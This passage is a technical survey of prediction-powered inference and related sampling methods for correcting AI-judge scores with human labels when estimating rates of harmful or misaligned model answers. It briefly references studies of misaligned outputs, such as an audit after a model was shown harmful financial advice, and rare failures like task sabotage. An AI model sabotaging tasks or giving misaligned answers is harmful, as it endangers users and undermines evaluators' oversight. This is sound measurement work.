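Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap for samples of fewer than 100 items, though many researchers regard it as the safe choice for awkward data. If a sample of 30 labels contains no harmful answer, none of its resamples will either. For continuous scores and rating scales, a t interval computed on the log-odds scale and converted back did better, averaging at least 95% coverage at every sample size tested.

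### When the judge matches every label

With few labels, a good judge can make plain PPI's interval too narrow. The judge in the running example disagrees with people on 6.5% of answers, so the chance that it agrees with them on all 30 randomly chosen answers is 0.935³⁰, or 13%. When that happens, the estimated correction and its estimated variance are both zero, so plain PPI reports the raw average of 12.5% with an interval of about 11.8% to 13.2%, just as it would for a judge that had memorized the labels. Mostly because of these perfect matches, plain PPI's coverage with 30 labels is about 84%. A perfect match on 30 answers is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 9.5%.

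Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers, one false alarm and one miss, to each condition's labelled sample, and disclosing them. The estimate stays at 12.5%, but the interval now runs from 3.7% to 21.3%. If the laboratory does this whenever the match is perfect, coverage rises to about 97%. The fix is crude, but the wide interval accurately reflects what 30 labels can establish. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, did not yet apply the fix automatically.

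Bayesian versions of PPI handle the problem with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown rates chosen before anyone sees the labels. Suppose the judge flagged 4 of the 30 answers, and people agreed with every verdict. With a uniform prior on the share of harmful answers in each group, the expected share is 5/6 among flagged answers and 1/28 among cleared ones. Weighting these by the pool's flag rate of 12.5% gives a harmful rate of 13.5%, with a 95% credible interval of roughly 8% to 22%. The laboratory may say that the target rate lies in this range with 95% probability, given the prior. This differs from 95% coverage, and the result depends heavily on the prior when there are only 30 labels. Under the uniform prior, harmful rates of 1% and 50% among cleared answers are equally likely before any labels are seen, which is why the estimate ends up above the judge's own average.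 With 400 labels, the prior would hardly matter.

### An uncertain weight

PPI++ has a further difficulty because it estimates the weight λ from the same few labels. Mani and colleagues prove that the standard variance formula, which treats the estimated λ as a known constant, always gives a smaller value than the formula for human labels alone, even when the judge's verdicts are random and using them makes the estimate worse. On protein structure data, where predictions and true labels had a correlation of 0.81, PPI++ intervals from 20 labels covered the true value 87% of the time.

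They also derive the bias exactly for an unlimited pool. For a judge with yes-or-no verdicts and a flag rate of p, their formula simplifies to

bias = −Cov(Y, Ŷ)(1 − 2p)/[n × Var(Ŷ)].

In the running example, this bias is −0.46/n. With 400 labels it is about a tenth of a percentage point, but with 20 labels it is −2.3 points, so a model with a true harmful rate of 10% would appear on average to have a rate of 7.7%. The bias makes the model look safer whenever the judge is better than chance and flags fewer than half of the answers. Cross-fitting λ removes the bias.

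Eyre and Madras, in *Regression for the Mean* (2024), found that PPI performs poorly with very few labels, sometimes worse than using the labels alone. They treat the correction as a regression problem in which λ is the slope of a line. A few points give a poor estimate of the slope, and a standard remedy in regression is to shrink that estimate towards zero. Arawjo tried shrinking λ towards fixed values and found that shrinking towards 0 makes too little use of a good judge, while shrinking towards 1 gives a poor judge too much influence.

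Arawjo's alternative, bootstrap-adaptive tuning, lets the labels choose the target. The software resamples the labelled answers 800 times, estimates λ each time, and computes τ, the share of resamples in which λ is at least one half. The final weight is

wλ + (1 − w)τ, with w = n/(n + 20),

where λ is the ordinary estimate, limited to the range from 0 to 1. For example, if 30 labels give a λ of 0.63 and τ is 0.80, the final weight is 0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.70. The software also widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in λ. With a strong judge, this can cost a few points of power compared with PPI++. In Arawjo's comparison, cross-fitting came slightly closer to the intended false-positive rate but gave wider intervals.

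The evidence for this method comes from extensive simulations rather than a proof. Arawjo tested nine corrected significance tests with 15, 30 or 80 human labels, in 2,046 scenarios per test where no true difference existed. Average false-positive rates were between 4.4% and 5.3%, compared with 15% to 17% for uncorrected judge scores. The worst single scenarios reached 10% to 12.5%, which is not alarming because chance alone would produce a worst case of about 11% with only 200 repetitions per scenario.

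Evalstats reports no judge-corrected results with fewer than 15 labels. Arawjo calls this cutoff only loosely informed by the simulations and recommends at least 30 labels per condition. The 2,046 simulated scenarios used continuous scores and rating scales instead of yes-or-no labels, so they don't show that 30 labels are enough to estimate a harmful rate of 2%. An interval with correct coverage can also be too wide to be useful. In the running example, 30 labels and PPI++ would give an interval extending about 8 points to either side of the estimate.

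### Improving the judge without spoiling the labels

Tuning the judge's prompt on the labels that later correct its scores makes the correction too small and the interval too narrow. The effect can be large even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose someone tries ten prompts that each disagree with people on 6.5% of answers, and keeps the one that does best on 30 labels. If the prompts make independent errors, there is a 76% chance that at least one matches all 30 labels. Real prompts for the same model make similar errors, which lowers this chance, but the best score still partly reflects luck. Arawjo considers it tuning even to read a few disagreements and adjust the wording, and compares tuning to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

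Setting aside some labels for tuning, at random and before anyone looks at them, avoids this problem but leaves fewer labels for the correction. If the laboratory uses 100 of its 400 labels for tuning and 300 for the correction, the PPI++ standard error rises from 1.12 to 1.29 points with an unchanged judge. Tuning offsets this increase only if it raises the squared correlation from 0.46 to about 0.60. A rewrite that fixes an obvious misunderstanding might do that, but a minor change of wording probably won't. A developer who tunes one judge and uses it on many models needs to set aside tuning labels only once.

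Cross-fitting uses every label for both tuning and correction. The laboratory splits the labels into halves A and B. It tunes one judge on A and corrects that judge's scores with B, tunes a second judge on B and corrects its scores with A, then averages the two estimates. This way, the laboratory never corrects a judge's scores with the labels it used to tune that judge. The laboratory has to score the pool twice, and the two tuning runs must not share information. Prompt-optimization software can easily keep the runs separate, but a person who has read all 400 labels can't, so a plain split is safer for prompts that people write by hand.

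(Cross-fitting λ alone doesn't repair a judge that the evaluator tuned on the same labels, because the errors that go into the correction are already too small.)

### Several answers to the same prompt

The formulas also assume that each label brings independent information. Evaluators often collect several answers per prompt, and a prompt that elicits one harmful answer will often elicit more. If there are m answers per prompt and the labels of two answers to the same prompt have correlation r, the variance of the average is

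[Var(Y)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The median of r, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, was about 0.75 in benchmark data that Arawjo collected, where models answered each question five times. At that value, the average of 400 labels from 80 prompts with five answers each has four times the variance it would have if the labels were independent, so it is only as precise as an average of 100 independent labels. A 95% interval calculated as if all 400 were independent has a coverage of about 67%.

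The laboratory can avoid the mistake by treating the prompt as the unit. It draws prompts at random, computes Y − λŶ for each labelled answer, averages these values within each prompt, and calculates the standard error from the spread of the prompt averages. It should also treat the prompt as the unit in the pool. If labelling is the main cost, labelling one answer from each of 400 prompts is much better than labelling five from each of 80.

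Sometimes the metric is defined on a larger unit than the labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* evaluates search engines using people's judgments of single documents, but the score, Precision@K, is the share of relevant documents among the first K results of a query. The judge gives each document a probability of being relevant. The method turns these probabilities into an expected score for each query, then applies PPI++ to whole queries. With 30 human-annotated queries and 60,000 judged ones from a shopping benchmark, using Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human-annotated queries would give without the judge. The much cheaper Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86. Judging 3,000 queries instead of 60,000 would have been nearly as good.

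An alignment evaluator could treat conversations the same way, with labels for single turns and a score for the whole conversation. But the paper tests only Precision@K, a simple average over documents. A score such as "at least one turn was deceptive" is harder to predict from separate probabilities for each turn, because the method assumes the judgments within a unit are independent. A wrong prediction would not bias the corrected estimate, but it would save fewer labels.

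### Many comparisons

If an evaluator compares two equally good models on 40 dimensions, with a 5% chance of a false positive on each, an average of two dimensions will show a significant difference. Automated audits score models on several dozen dimensions, so a developer who discusses only the significant differences is partly discussing noise. Comparing many models has the same effect, since k models make k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Eight models make 28 pairs, and 28 independent tests would have a 76% chance of producing at least one false positive.

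The Šidák correction widens the intervals so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain their true values. If the laboratory had eight models like the one in the running example, with 400 labels for each, there would be 28 pairs to compare. The correction would raise the confidence level of each interval from 95% to 0.95^(1/28), or 99.8%, which replaces 1.96 standard errors with 3.12. An interval for the difference between two models would widen from 3.1 to 4.9 points on either side.

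Each interval must be sound before a correction for multiple comparisons widens it. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for a small model that sorts customer-support messages and ran them all on 120 messages with known answers. Arawjo then drew random samples of 20 messages to simulate a small evaluation. The highest-scoring prompt in a sample was an inferior one 43% of the time. Even with a Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals for the differences between pairs of prompts missed the true difference in about 90% of samples.

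Applying the same correction to Bonett–Price intervals reduced this to 0.6%. These intervals are for yes-or-no results on the same items, and they add one imaginary disagreement in each direction, much like the fix for a perfect match. This caution makes bad prompts harder to rule out. With 20 messages, the corrected intervals could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples, compared with 97% with 80 messages.

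For significance tests, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure with at least 30 items per condition. The procedure uses resampling to measure how strongly the comparisons depend on one another, and corrects less when the dependence is strong. In simulations with three conditions, judge-corrected tests still had about 9 percentage points more power than tests using human labels alone after correction for multiple comparisons. Paired comparisons also require people to label the same items under every condition.

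### Looking at the results early

Evaluators also make multiple comparisons when they check results as labels come in and stop once a difference appears significant. Each check is another chance for a false positive. With five equally spaced checks, the false-positive rate of an ordinary 5% test rises to about 14%, and with ten it rises to about 19%.

If the laboratory fixes the number of looks in advance, it can divide the 5% among them. Five looks at 99% confidence each keep the total error at or below 5%. For an unlimited number of looks it needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain the target rate at once with 95% probability. One version, approximate for data that are not normally distributed, has a half-width of

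s × √{[(nr + 1)/(n²r)] × ln[(nr + 1)/0.0025]},

where s is the standard deviation per label and r is a constant that the evaluator sets beforehand to make the interval narrowest near a chosen n. At its best this is about 3.03 standard errors instead of 1.96. For the PPI++ estimate with 400 labels, the half-width grows from 2.2 to 3.4 points. That is more than the 2.9 points from the human labels alone with a single look at the end, so the freedom to stop at any time costs more than the judge saves. It makes sense for a laboratory that monitors a deployed model indefinitely, and much less for a single evaluation before a release. A laboratory that also uses early results to choose which answers to label next needs further adjustments.

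### Rankings

A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once, but usually presents a single order. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, instead give each model a rank set, the range of positions that the data allow. They estimate the win rates of all k models together with PPI++, and compute how the errors in these estimates vary and correlate. Model A ranks above model B only if the difference between their estimated win rates exceeds

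√c × (standard error of the difference),

where c is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. A model's best possible position is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, and its worst is k minus the number it clearly beats. In large samples, all the rank sets contain the true positions at once with a probability of at least 95%.

The test used 12 models and human votes from Chatbot Arena. Each of 1,000 repetitions drew 6,336 comparisons, of which 990, or 15 per pair of models, kept their human vote. Since nobody knows the true ranking, Chatzi and colleagues used rank sets from all 6,336 human votes as the reference. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most frequent position differed from the reference for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. With the correction, it differed for 3. Rank sets based on the 990 votes plus verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude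 3 Opus offered a better trade-off between size and agreement with the reference than rank sets based on the votes alone, but those using GPT-3.5 did not.

The method is more cautious than a ranking requires. For 12 models, √c is about 4.6, while a Šidák correction for all 66 pairs would require a difference of only 3.4 standard errors. The larger threshold covers every possible combination of the 12 win rates, but a ranking only compares pairs. A laboratory could therefore use the Šidák correction to get smaller rank sets from the same data.

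### Subgroups

A model with an overall harmful rate of 10% may have a rate of 3% on medical questions and 30% on questions about drugs. If the laboratory spreads 400 labels evenly over 40 topics, it has ten per topic, which is too few for PPI++ to help much. The estimate for the worst-looking topic will also usually be too high, since the evaluator picked that topic for its high estimate.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, borrow a solution from survey statistics. They first compute a PPI++ estimate for each subgroup, then pull it towards a prediction based on all the subgroups, such as a line relating each subgroup's average label to its average judge score. The smoothed estimate is

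γ × (subgroup's own estimate) + (1 − γ) × (prediction), with γ = σ²/(σ² + d).

Here d is the variance of the subgroup's own estimate and σ² is the variance of the true subgroup rates around the prediction. The estimate barely changes for a subgroup with many labels, but moves most of the way to the prediction for a subgroup with few. A second version also accounts for some subgroups belonging to the same larger category.

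One test estimated the accuracy of the model phi-4 on 34 types of task, using a random tenth of 9,324 benchmark questions, or about 27 per type. Earlier models' results on the same questions replaced judge scores. The table shows the typical error in percentage points over 100 repetitions, with a weak predictor (whether one small model answered correctly) and a strong one (the share of earlier models that answered correctly).

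| Method | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Plain PPI | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| PPI++ | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Smoothed PPI++ | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Smoothed, with categories | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The other test used a real AI judge, GPT-5 nano, and 68,371 answers that users had rated for satisfaction from 1 to 100. The answers fell into 63 subgroups, one for each combination of 21 models and three types of conversation. The ratings of a random tenth of the answers served as the labels. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with single ratings, so PPI++ reduced the typical error just slightly, from 2.51 to 2.42 points. But the judge was quite good at telling which subgroups did worse, as its average scores had a correlation of 0.93 with average ratings across subgroups. Smoothing uses this second correlation, and with added information such as the length of the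 answer, it reduced the error to 1.53 points. In the quarter of subgroups with the least precise estimates, the average width of the intervals fell from 15 to 7 points.

Coverage in these tests averaged close to 95% across subgroups, but it can be much lower for a subgroup that differs sharply from the prediction, and in alignment those are the subgroups to worry about. Suppose subgroup rates typically lie within 5 points of the prediction, and one subgroup's own estimate has a standard error of 10 points. Then γ is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2. If that subgroup's true harmful rate is 20 points above the prediction, its smoothed estimate will on average be only 4 points above. Kawano and colleagues provide a cross-validation score for choosing between smoothed and unsmoothed estimates, but the score is based on overall error. A laboratory that uses smoothing to get a general picture should still collect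 enough labels to produce a separate estimate for any subgroup where a high failure rate would be dangerous.

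## Choosing which answers humans should label

To get enough labels for a dangerous subgroup, a laboratory has to label answers in that subgroup at a higher rate than other answers. Its estimate of the overall rate can still be unbiased, provided the laboratory gives every answer some chance of being labelled, sets that chance before anyone sees the human label, and records it.

### Weighting each label by its chance

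Let π be an answer's chance of getting a human label. It may depend on anything the laboratory knows beforehand, such as the judge's verdict or the topic. For each of the 10,000 answers, the laboratory calculates

Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ)/π if a person labelled it, or just Ŷ if nobody did,

and averages the results. If π is 0.10, a labelled answer stands for ten similar ones, so the judge's error on it counts ten times. The answer contributes the first quantity with probability π and the second with probability 1 − π. On average it contributes Ŷ + π(Y − Ŷ)/π = Y, however wrong the judge is. This is inverse-probability weighting, an old tool of survey statistics. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine it with AI predictions and point out that equal chances for all answers give plain PPI.

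Suppose the judge flags 1,250 of the 10,000 answers. Its flags are wrong much more often than its clearances, so the laboratory labels 12% of the flagged answers (150) and 1 in 35 of the cleared ones (250). People overrule the judge on 54 of the flagged answers and 6 of the cleared ones. Each false alarm counts as 1/0.12 = 8.33 answers and each miss as 35, so the estimated number of harmful answers is

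1,250 − 54 × 8.33 + 6 × 35 = 1,250 − 450 + 210 = 1,010,

or 10.1%. Without the weights, the 400 labels would suggest a harmful rate of 25.5%, because the sample contains so many flagged answers.

Zrnic and Candès give the variance for a total of M answers:

{Var(Y) + average of [(Y − Ŷ)² × (1/π − 1)]}/M.

The variance is smallest when π, the chance that a human labels an answer, is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the square root of the chance that the judge is wrong. In the running example, the usual judge is wrong about 36% of the answers it flags and 2.3% of those it clears. The square roots are 0.60 and 0.15, so the laboratory should label flagged answers about four times as often, even though the judge is wrong about them almost 16 times as often. The standard error is then 1.05 points, compared with 1.28 for plain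 PPI with equal labeling chances.

### Reviewing only flagged or disputed answers

If people review only the flagged answers, π is zero for all the others, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. In the example, the weighted estimate would settle at 8%, the share of answers that are both flagged and harmful. It would miss the 200 harmful answers that the judge clears, even if people labelled all 1,250 flagged ones. A new model whose harmful answers were harder for the judge to spot could get a lower estimate than its predecessor while producing more harmful answers.

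Having people review only the answers on which two judges disagree has the same flaw. Suppose people label all of those answers correctly, but both judges miss the same 100 harmful answers and flag the same 150 harmless ones. The laboratory would report that 10.5% of answers are harmful. If both judges instead missed the same 150 harmful answers and flagged the same 50 harmless ones, it would report 9%. The laboratory can't tell how large these shared errors are unless people also label some answers on which the judges agree.

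A random sample of the unreviewed answers solves the problem, but it can't be tiny. If people label 100 cleared answers and find nothing harmful, up to about 3% of cleared answers could still be harmful, which would add 2.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The laboratory also has to control which answers are selected. If users decide which answers to rate, the laboratory doesn't know each answer's chance of being rated and has to estimate it, which adds another source of error.

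### Splitting the answers into groups

The laboratory can also split the answers into groups, called strata, and decide how many randomly chosen answers to label in each, instead of giving each answer its own chance of being labelled. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, usually form ten groups by judge score. They calculate a PPI++ estimate within each group, with its own weight λ, and average the estimates according to each group's share of all answers.

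If the judge overrates some kinds of answers and underrates others, a single correction for all answers is a compromise between them. In a simulation with two groups like this, PPI++ was barely better than human labels alone, while the stratified version gave much narrower intervals. Stratifying also prevents the sample from containing too many high-scoring answers by chance. Fisch and colleagues prove that if each group gets labels in proportion to its size, the stratified estimate's variance in large samples is never higher than that of PPI++.

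The laboratory can often do better by giving more labels to some groups. The best number for a group is proportional to

(group's share of all answers) × (standard deviation of Y − λŶ within the group).

With yes-or-no verdicts, the natural groups are the flagged and the cleared answers. The verdict is constant within each group, so the correction cancels out and the estimate is a weighted average of the two groups' average human labels. The standard deviations are 0.48 and 0.15, which leads to 126 labels for flagged answers and 274 for cleared ones. The table compares the designs, each with 400 labels on average.

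| Design | Flagged answers labelled | Cleared answers labelled | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling, no judge | 50 | 350 | 1.50 |
| Random labelling, PPI++ | 50 | 350 | 1.12 |
| Unequal chances, weighted plain PPI | 150 | 250 | 1.05 |
| Two groups, proportional labels | 50 | 350 | 1.12 |
| Two groups, best allocation | 126 | 274 | 0.98 |

The best allocation makes the 400 labels worth about 950 random ones, compared with 720 for PPI++.

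In practice, nobody knows the standard deviations before labelling. Fisch and colleagues predict them from the judge's confidence. A bad prediction makes the estimate less precise, but the intervals keep their coverage in large samples.

Tests of the method used three datasets, with small specialised models as judges. The first has 2,727 summaries, which people checked for claims that the source document doesn't support. The second, AttributedQA, pairs answers to questions with documents that should support them. The third has the galaxy images from the original PPI paper. PPI++ gave intervals about 10%, 20% and 25% narrower, respectively, than human labels alone, and the best stratified results were about 20%, 30% and 35% narrower. On the summaries, 300 human labels with a judge gave about the same precision as 600 without one.

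### Labelling where the judge is likely to be wrong

Zrnic and Candès's method, active inference, gives each answer its own chance of being labeled by a human. If the judge gives a probability p that an answer is harmful, they measure the judge's uncertainty as 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. They scale these values so that the expected number of labels fits the budget. For scores on a continuous scale, they train a second model on older labels to predict the size of the judge's errors. In the best case across survey, census and protein data, active inference saved more than 80% of the labels that a method without predictions would need.

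This method works poorly when the judge is confident but wrong. Suppose the judge is nearly certain about every answer it clears, so the laboratory labels only 0.5% of them (about 44) and spends the other 356 labels on flagged answers. Each miss that people find counts as 200 answers and adds 2 points to the estimate. The standard error is 2.05 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. In 37% of samples, people find no misses, and the laboratory would typically report about 8%, with an interval of 7.2% to 8.8%. The estimate is still unbiased over many repetitions, but only because occasional high values offset the many low ones.

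Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the active chances with equal ones. If the laboratory averages the two, it labels 2.25% of cleared answers instead of 0.5%, and the standard error falls from 2.05 to 1.09 points.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from data. They make each answer's chance proportional to

(active chance)^(1 − ρ) × (equal chance)^ρ,

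so that ρ = 0 is fully active and ρ = 1 is random labelling. They first label a small "burn-in" sample to learn where the predictions go wrong, then choose the ρ with the smallest predicted variance, allowing for errors in that forecast.

One test by Li and colleagues estimated how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election. When the prediction model had little training data, active labelling gave a smaller effective sample size than random labelling, while the robust version beat both. Other tests included three text-labelling tasks in which GPT-4o reported its own confidence. Labelling in proportion to its reported doubt often produced wide intervals, and the robust version was essentially never worse than active or random labelling. The robust version's theoretical guarantee holds only in large samples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that results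 depend on how much forecast error the method allows for. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also address the brittleness of active labelling. Their method makes each item's chance of being labelled a smooth function of the judge's uncertainty, and learns which such function gives the lowest variance.

### How much comes from sampling and how much from correction

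Most tests of these methods compare them with random labelling, which ignores judge scores when choosing answers. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, test how much the more elaborate methods improve on a simple one that already uses the scores. Their reference method splits the answers into ten groups by score, has people label the same share of each group, and takes the weighted average of the human labels. The scores affect only which answers people label, and the estimate contains no correction.

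The study used human preferences from AlpacaFarm (648 comparisons), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017), with a Mistral and a Qwen model as judges. It also used 19 AttributedQA systems with 1,000 answers each. All these answers already had human labels, so the researchers could hide them, reveal only those a method selected, and compare its estimate with the true average. The next table shows how the mean squared error changed relative to the reference method when people labelled a quarter of the answers.

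| Change to the reference method | Preference data | AttributedQA |
|---|---|---|
| No score groups | 7% to 62% higher | nearly three times as high for one system |
| Best possible linear correction | 1.0% to 3.5% lower | 1.5% to 5.3% lower |
| Correction fitted to the labels (ridge regression) | 0.1% to 0.5% higher | 2.5% lower to 0.4% higher |
| More labels where the judge's scores imply more variation | 7.1% lower to 3.9% higher | 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher |

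The "best possible" correction uses weights calculated from all the human labels, which no real evaluator would have. Even so, it adds little once answers are grouped by score, because grouping and correcting use the same information. Without score groups, a fitted correction reduced the error on the preference data by 5% to 38%. With ten groups, the answers within each group have such similar scores that little is left to correct.

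Changing the allocation can reduce or increase the error much more. For one AttributedQA system, people gave the same verdict on every answer in each of the five lowest-scoring groups, so moving labels elsewhere halved the error. For another, the judge rated the answers in the top group as almost certainly good, so the allocation rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. But people rejected 23% of those answers, and the error rose by 72%. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before using them reduced the error in 20 of 27 cases, while making them more extreme increased it in 26.

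A laboratory could learn the allocation from a pilot sample instead, but reusing the pilot labels can bias the estimate. If the pilot happens to find no harmful answers in a group, that group will get few further labels to correct the misleading zero. If it finds unusually many, the group will get more labels, which will pull the estimate back down. Averaging all the labels in each group therefore tends to underestimate a low harmful rate. In the AttributedQA tests, this averaging caused biases of up to 1.8 points, and nominal 95% intervals had only 75% to 91% coverage.

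A compromise between the learned allocation and the one based on judge scores had lower error than the score-based allocation alone for 17 of the 19 systems. However, its coverage was still only 88% to 94%, and it helped in just one of eight preference settings. Liu and colleagues also tried an unbiased way to combine the pilot and later labels, but its coverage under the fully learned allocation was 85% to 93% because small samples often gave standard errors that were far too low.

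How much active labelling appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. With a budget of 250 labels, a version of the robust method from Li and colleagues beat random labelling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple reference method for only four. The method controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the budget in about 48% of runs.

More accurate estimates for individual systems can still lead to a worse choice between them. Allocating labels by judge scores reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but with 100 labels per system it led to the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation. Choosing a winner depends on the estimated differences between systems, and errors in the same direction partly cancel in those differences. Allocating by judge scores reduced this cancellation.

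Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional random samples within score groups and a weighted average of the human labels. Five to ten groups worked in their tests, though small budgets may need fewer. HelpSteer3 also has four task categories, so using ten score groups per category produced 40 groups, and with 100 labels, 30 of those groups had only two labels each. The advice is sensible for most laboratories because the method needs no pilot or fitted correction, and an overconfident judge can't harm it in the way it can harm active labelling. The running example suggests that a better allocation is worth trying when earlier evaluations have shown where the judge makes errors.

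### Choosing the next answer as labels arrive

A laboratory can also update its plan after every label. The sequential version of active inference goes through the answers in a fixed order and decides whether to label each one, but it can't return to an answer it has skipped. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, remove this restriction. In each round, their algorithm

1. gives every unlabelled answer a chance q of being next, with half of the total probability shared equally and half in proportion to the prediction model's uncertainty;
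2. draws one answer and gets its label;
3. calculates an estimate for the round; and
4. updates the prediction model with the new label.

With M answers in total, the estimate for the round is

[sum of earlier labels + sum of predictions for all other answers + (Y − prediction)/q]/M,

where Y and the prediction in the last term belong to the answer just drawn. The final estimate is the average over all rounds. Each round is unbiased given everything that came before, because the algorithm fixes q and the predictions before it sees the new label. Sharing half of the probability equally keeps q from getting too close to zero.

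The researchers tested the method on eight datasets, labelling 2.5% to 25% of the cases. Two datasets were used to estimate language models' accuracy, one on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro and the other on 9,574 questions from a mixture of other benchmarks, with about 2,200 models for each. Coverage was close to 95% on seven datasets, but it fell to 65% with the fewest labels on credit card fraud, where only about one transaction in 640 is fraudulent.

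On the other seven datasets, Pro-Active Inference was more precise than sequential active inference in 62 of 70 combinations of dataset and budget. But it beat PPI with random labelling on only four of the seven, including both language-model sets, and randomly chosen labels alone on five. On the three datasets where it lost to PPI, updating the model after each label tended to make its predictions worse. When Wu and colleagues stopped the updates, the method beat PPI on all three but no longer did so on the language-model sets. An evaluator should therefore check on older data that updating improves the predictions before relying on it.

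### Ranking models when the comparisons are not random

Leaderboards based on human votes often choose adaptively which two models a user compares, for example by showing the top models more often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to this case with a method called PP-Rank. It estimates a Bradley–Terry score for each model, where the difference between two models' scores determines how often one beats the other. Real preferences rarely fit this pattern exactly, so without weights the scores depend on how often each pair appears, and the ranking partly reflects which pairs the platform chose to show.

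PP-Rank starts with the judge's predicted preferences for every pair of models on a large set of prompts that no person has rated. It then corrects these predictions using the differences between human and judge preferences on the rated comparisons, weighting each difference by 1/π, where π is the chance that the platform would choose that pair for that prompt. As in PPI++, a further weight λ controls how much the judge's predictions count.

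The main test used real prompts, answers from ten models, and the averaged scores of ten AI judges. A reward model simulated the human votes. Each trial had 10,000 votes, plus 30,000 prompts with only judge scores. The platform chose a random pair of models 10% of the time and otherwise a pair from the current top five.

Sargent and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for the differences between all 45 pairs of scores. The lowest coverage among them was 88% for PP-Rank and 0% for PPI++, which assumes random sampling. Under three other ways of choosing pairs, PP-Rank's lowest coverage stayed at 87% to 88%, while PPI++'s ranged from 0% to 86% and was high only when the choice was nearly uniform. PP-Rank also had a mean squared error 30% to 36% lower than weighted votes without a judge. This reduction may be smaller with real voters, since a reward model may agree with AI judges more than people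 do.

Another test measured how often the platform could correctly certify the best of ten models. With random pairs and votes alone, it succeeded in 38% of trials. Focusing on pairs that could still affect the answer raised this to 52%, and adding the judge through PP-Rank raised it to 74%.

With a good judge, the platform can make fewer random comparisons, but it still needs some. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of choosing a pair shrinks to zero, the standard error of a well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can't keep halving each time the number of votes quadruples, as it usually would. This holds for any judge as long as individual human votes are partly unpredictable. In a simulation where some models cost much more to run than others, a judge that gave the exact probability of each vote reduced the cost of the comparisons by 53% at about the same precision.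 A judge halfway between that and an uninformative one reduced it by 14%.

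## Estimating rare harmful or misaligned behaviour

The model in the running example gives a harmful answer one time in ten. The failures that worry developers most, such as sabotaging a task or helping someone make a weapon, should be far rarer in any model close to release. They still matter, because a model that fails on 0.1% of a million daily answers fails a thousand times a day.

### False alarms at a rate of 0.1%

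Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| People call it harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 99% of answers, but it flags about 1.1% of answers, eleven times the true rate, and about 93% of its flags are false. Its squared correlation with the human labels is 0.058, so using it would reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 6%.

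In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses an AI model to label a daily sample and estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They point out that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune the labelling prompt to minimise false alarms, provided it still catches enough violations, and treat a sudden rise in the estimate as suspect until experts have checked the items behind it.

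Correcting for false alarms requires knowing their rate very precisely. If the laboratory assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.9% when the true rate was 1.0%, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a harmful rate of 0.23%, more than double the true rate of 0.1%. According to Shen and colleagues' analysis, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 999 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity when the harmful rate is 0.1%, compared with nine times as much when it is 10%.

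### When people find no failures

If 0.1% of answers are failures, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of containing none. The normal interval from the human labels then contains only 0% and misses the true rate, so its actual coverage is about 33%.

The judge doesn't help when the human labels include no harmful answers. The covariance between the human labels and the judge's is then zero, so PPI++ gives the judge no weight and produces the same zero-width interval. Plain PPI's interval extends about a percentage point to either side of its estimate, ten times the rate being estimated. The Rogan–Gladen correction and the threshold test from Feng and colleagues both need an estimate of the judge's sensitivity, which can't be computed without answers labelled harmful.

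In their human audit, Liu and colleagues found no misaligned answers among the 80 the model gave after it was shown harmful financial advice as a document. Their resampling interval for the misalignment rate in these answers runs from 0 to 0.

An exact bound avoids the problem. If the true rate is θ, the probability of finding no failure in n random answers is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

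(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

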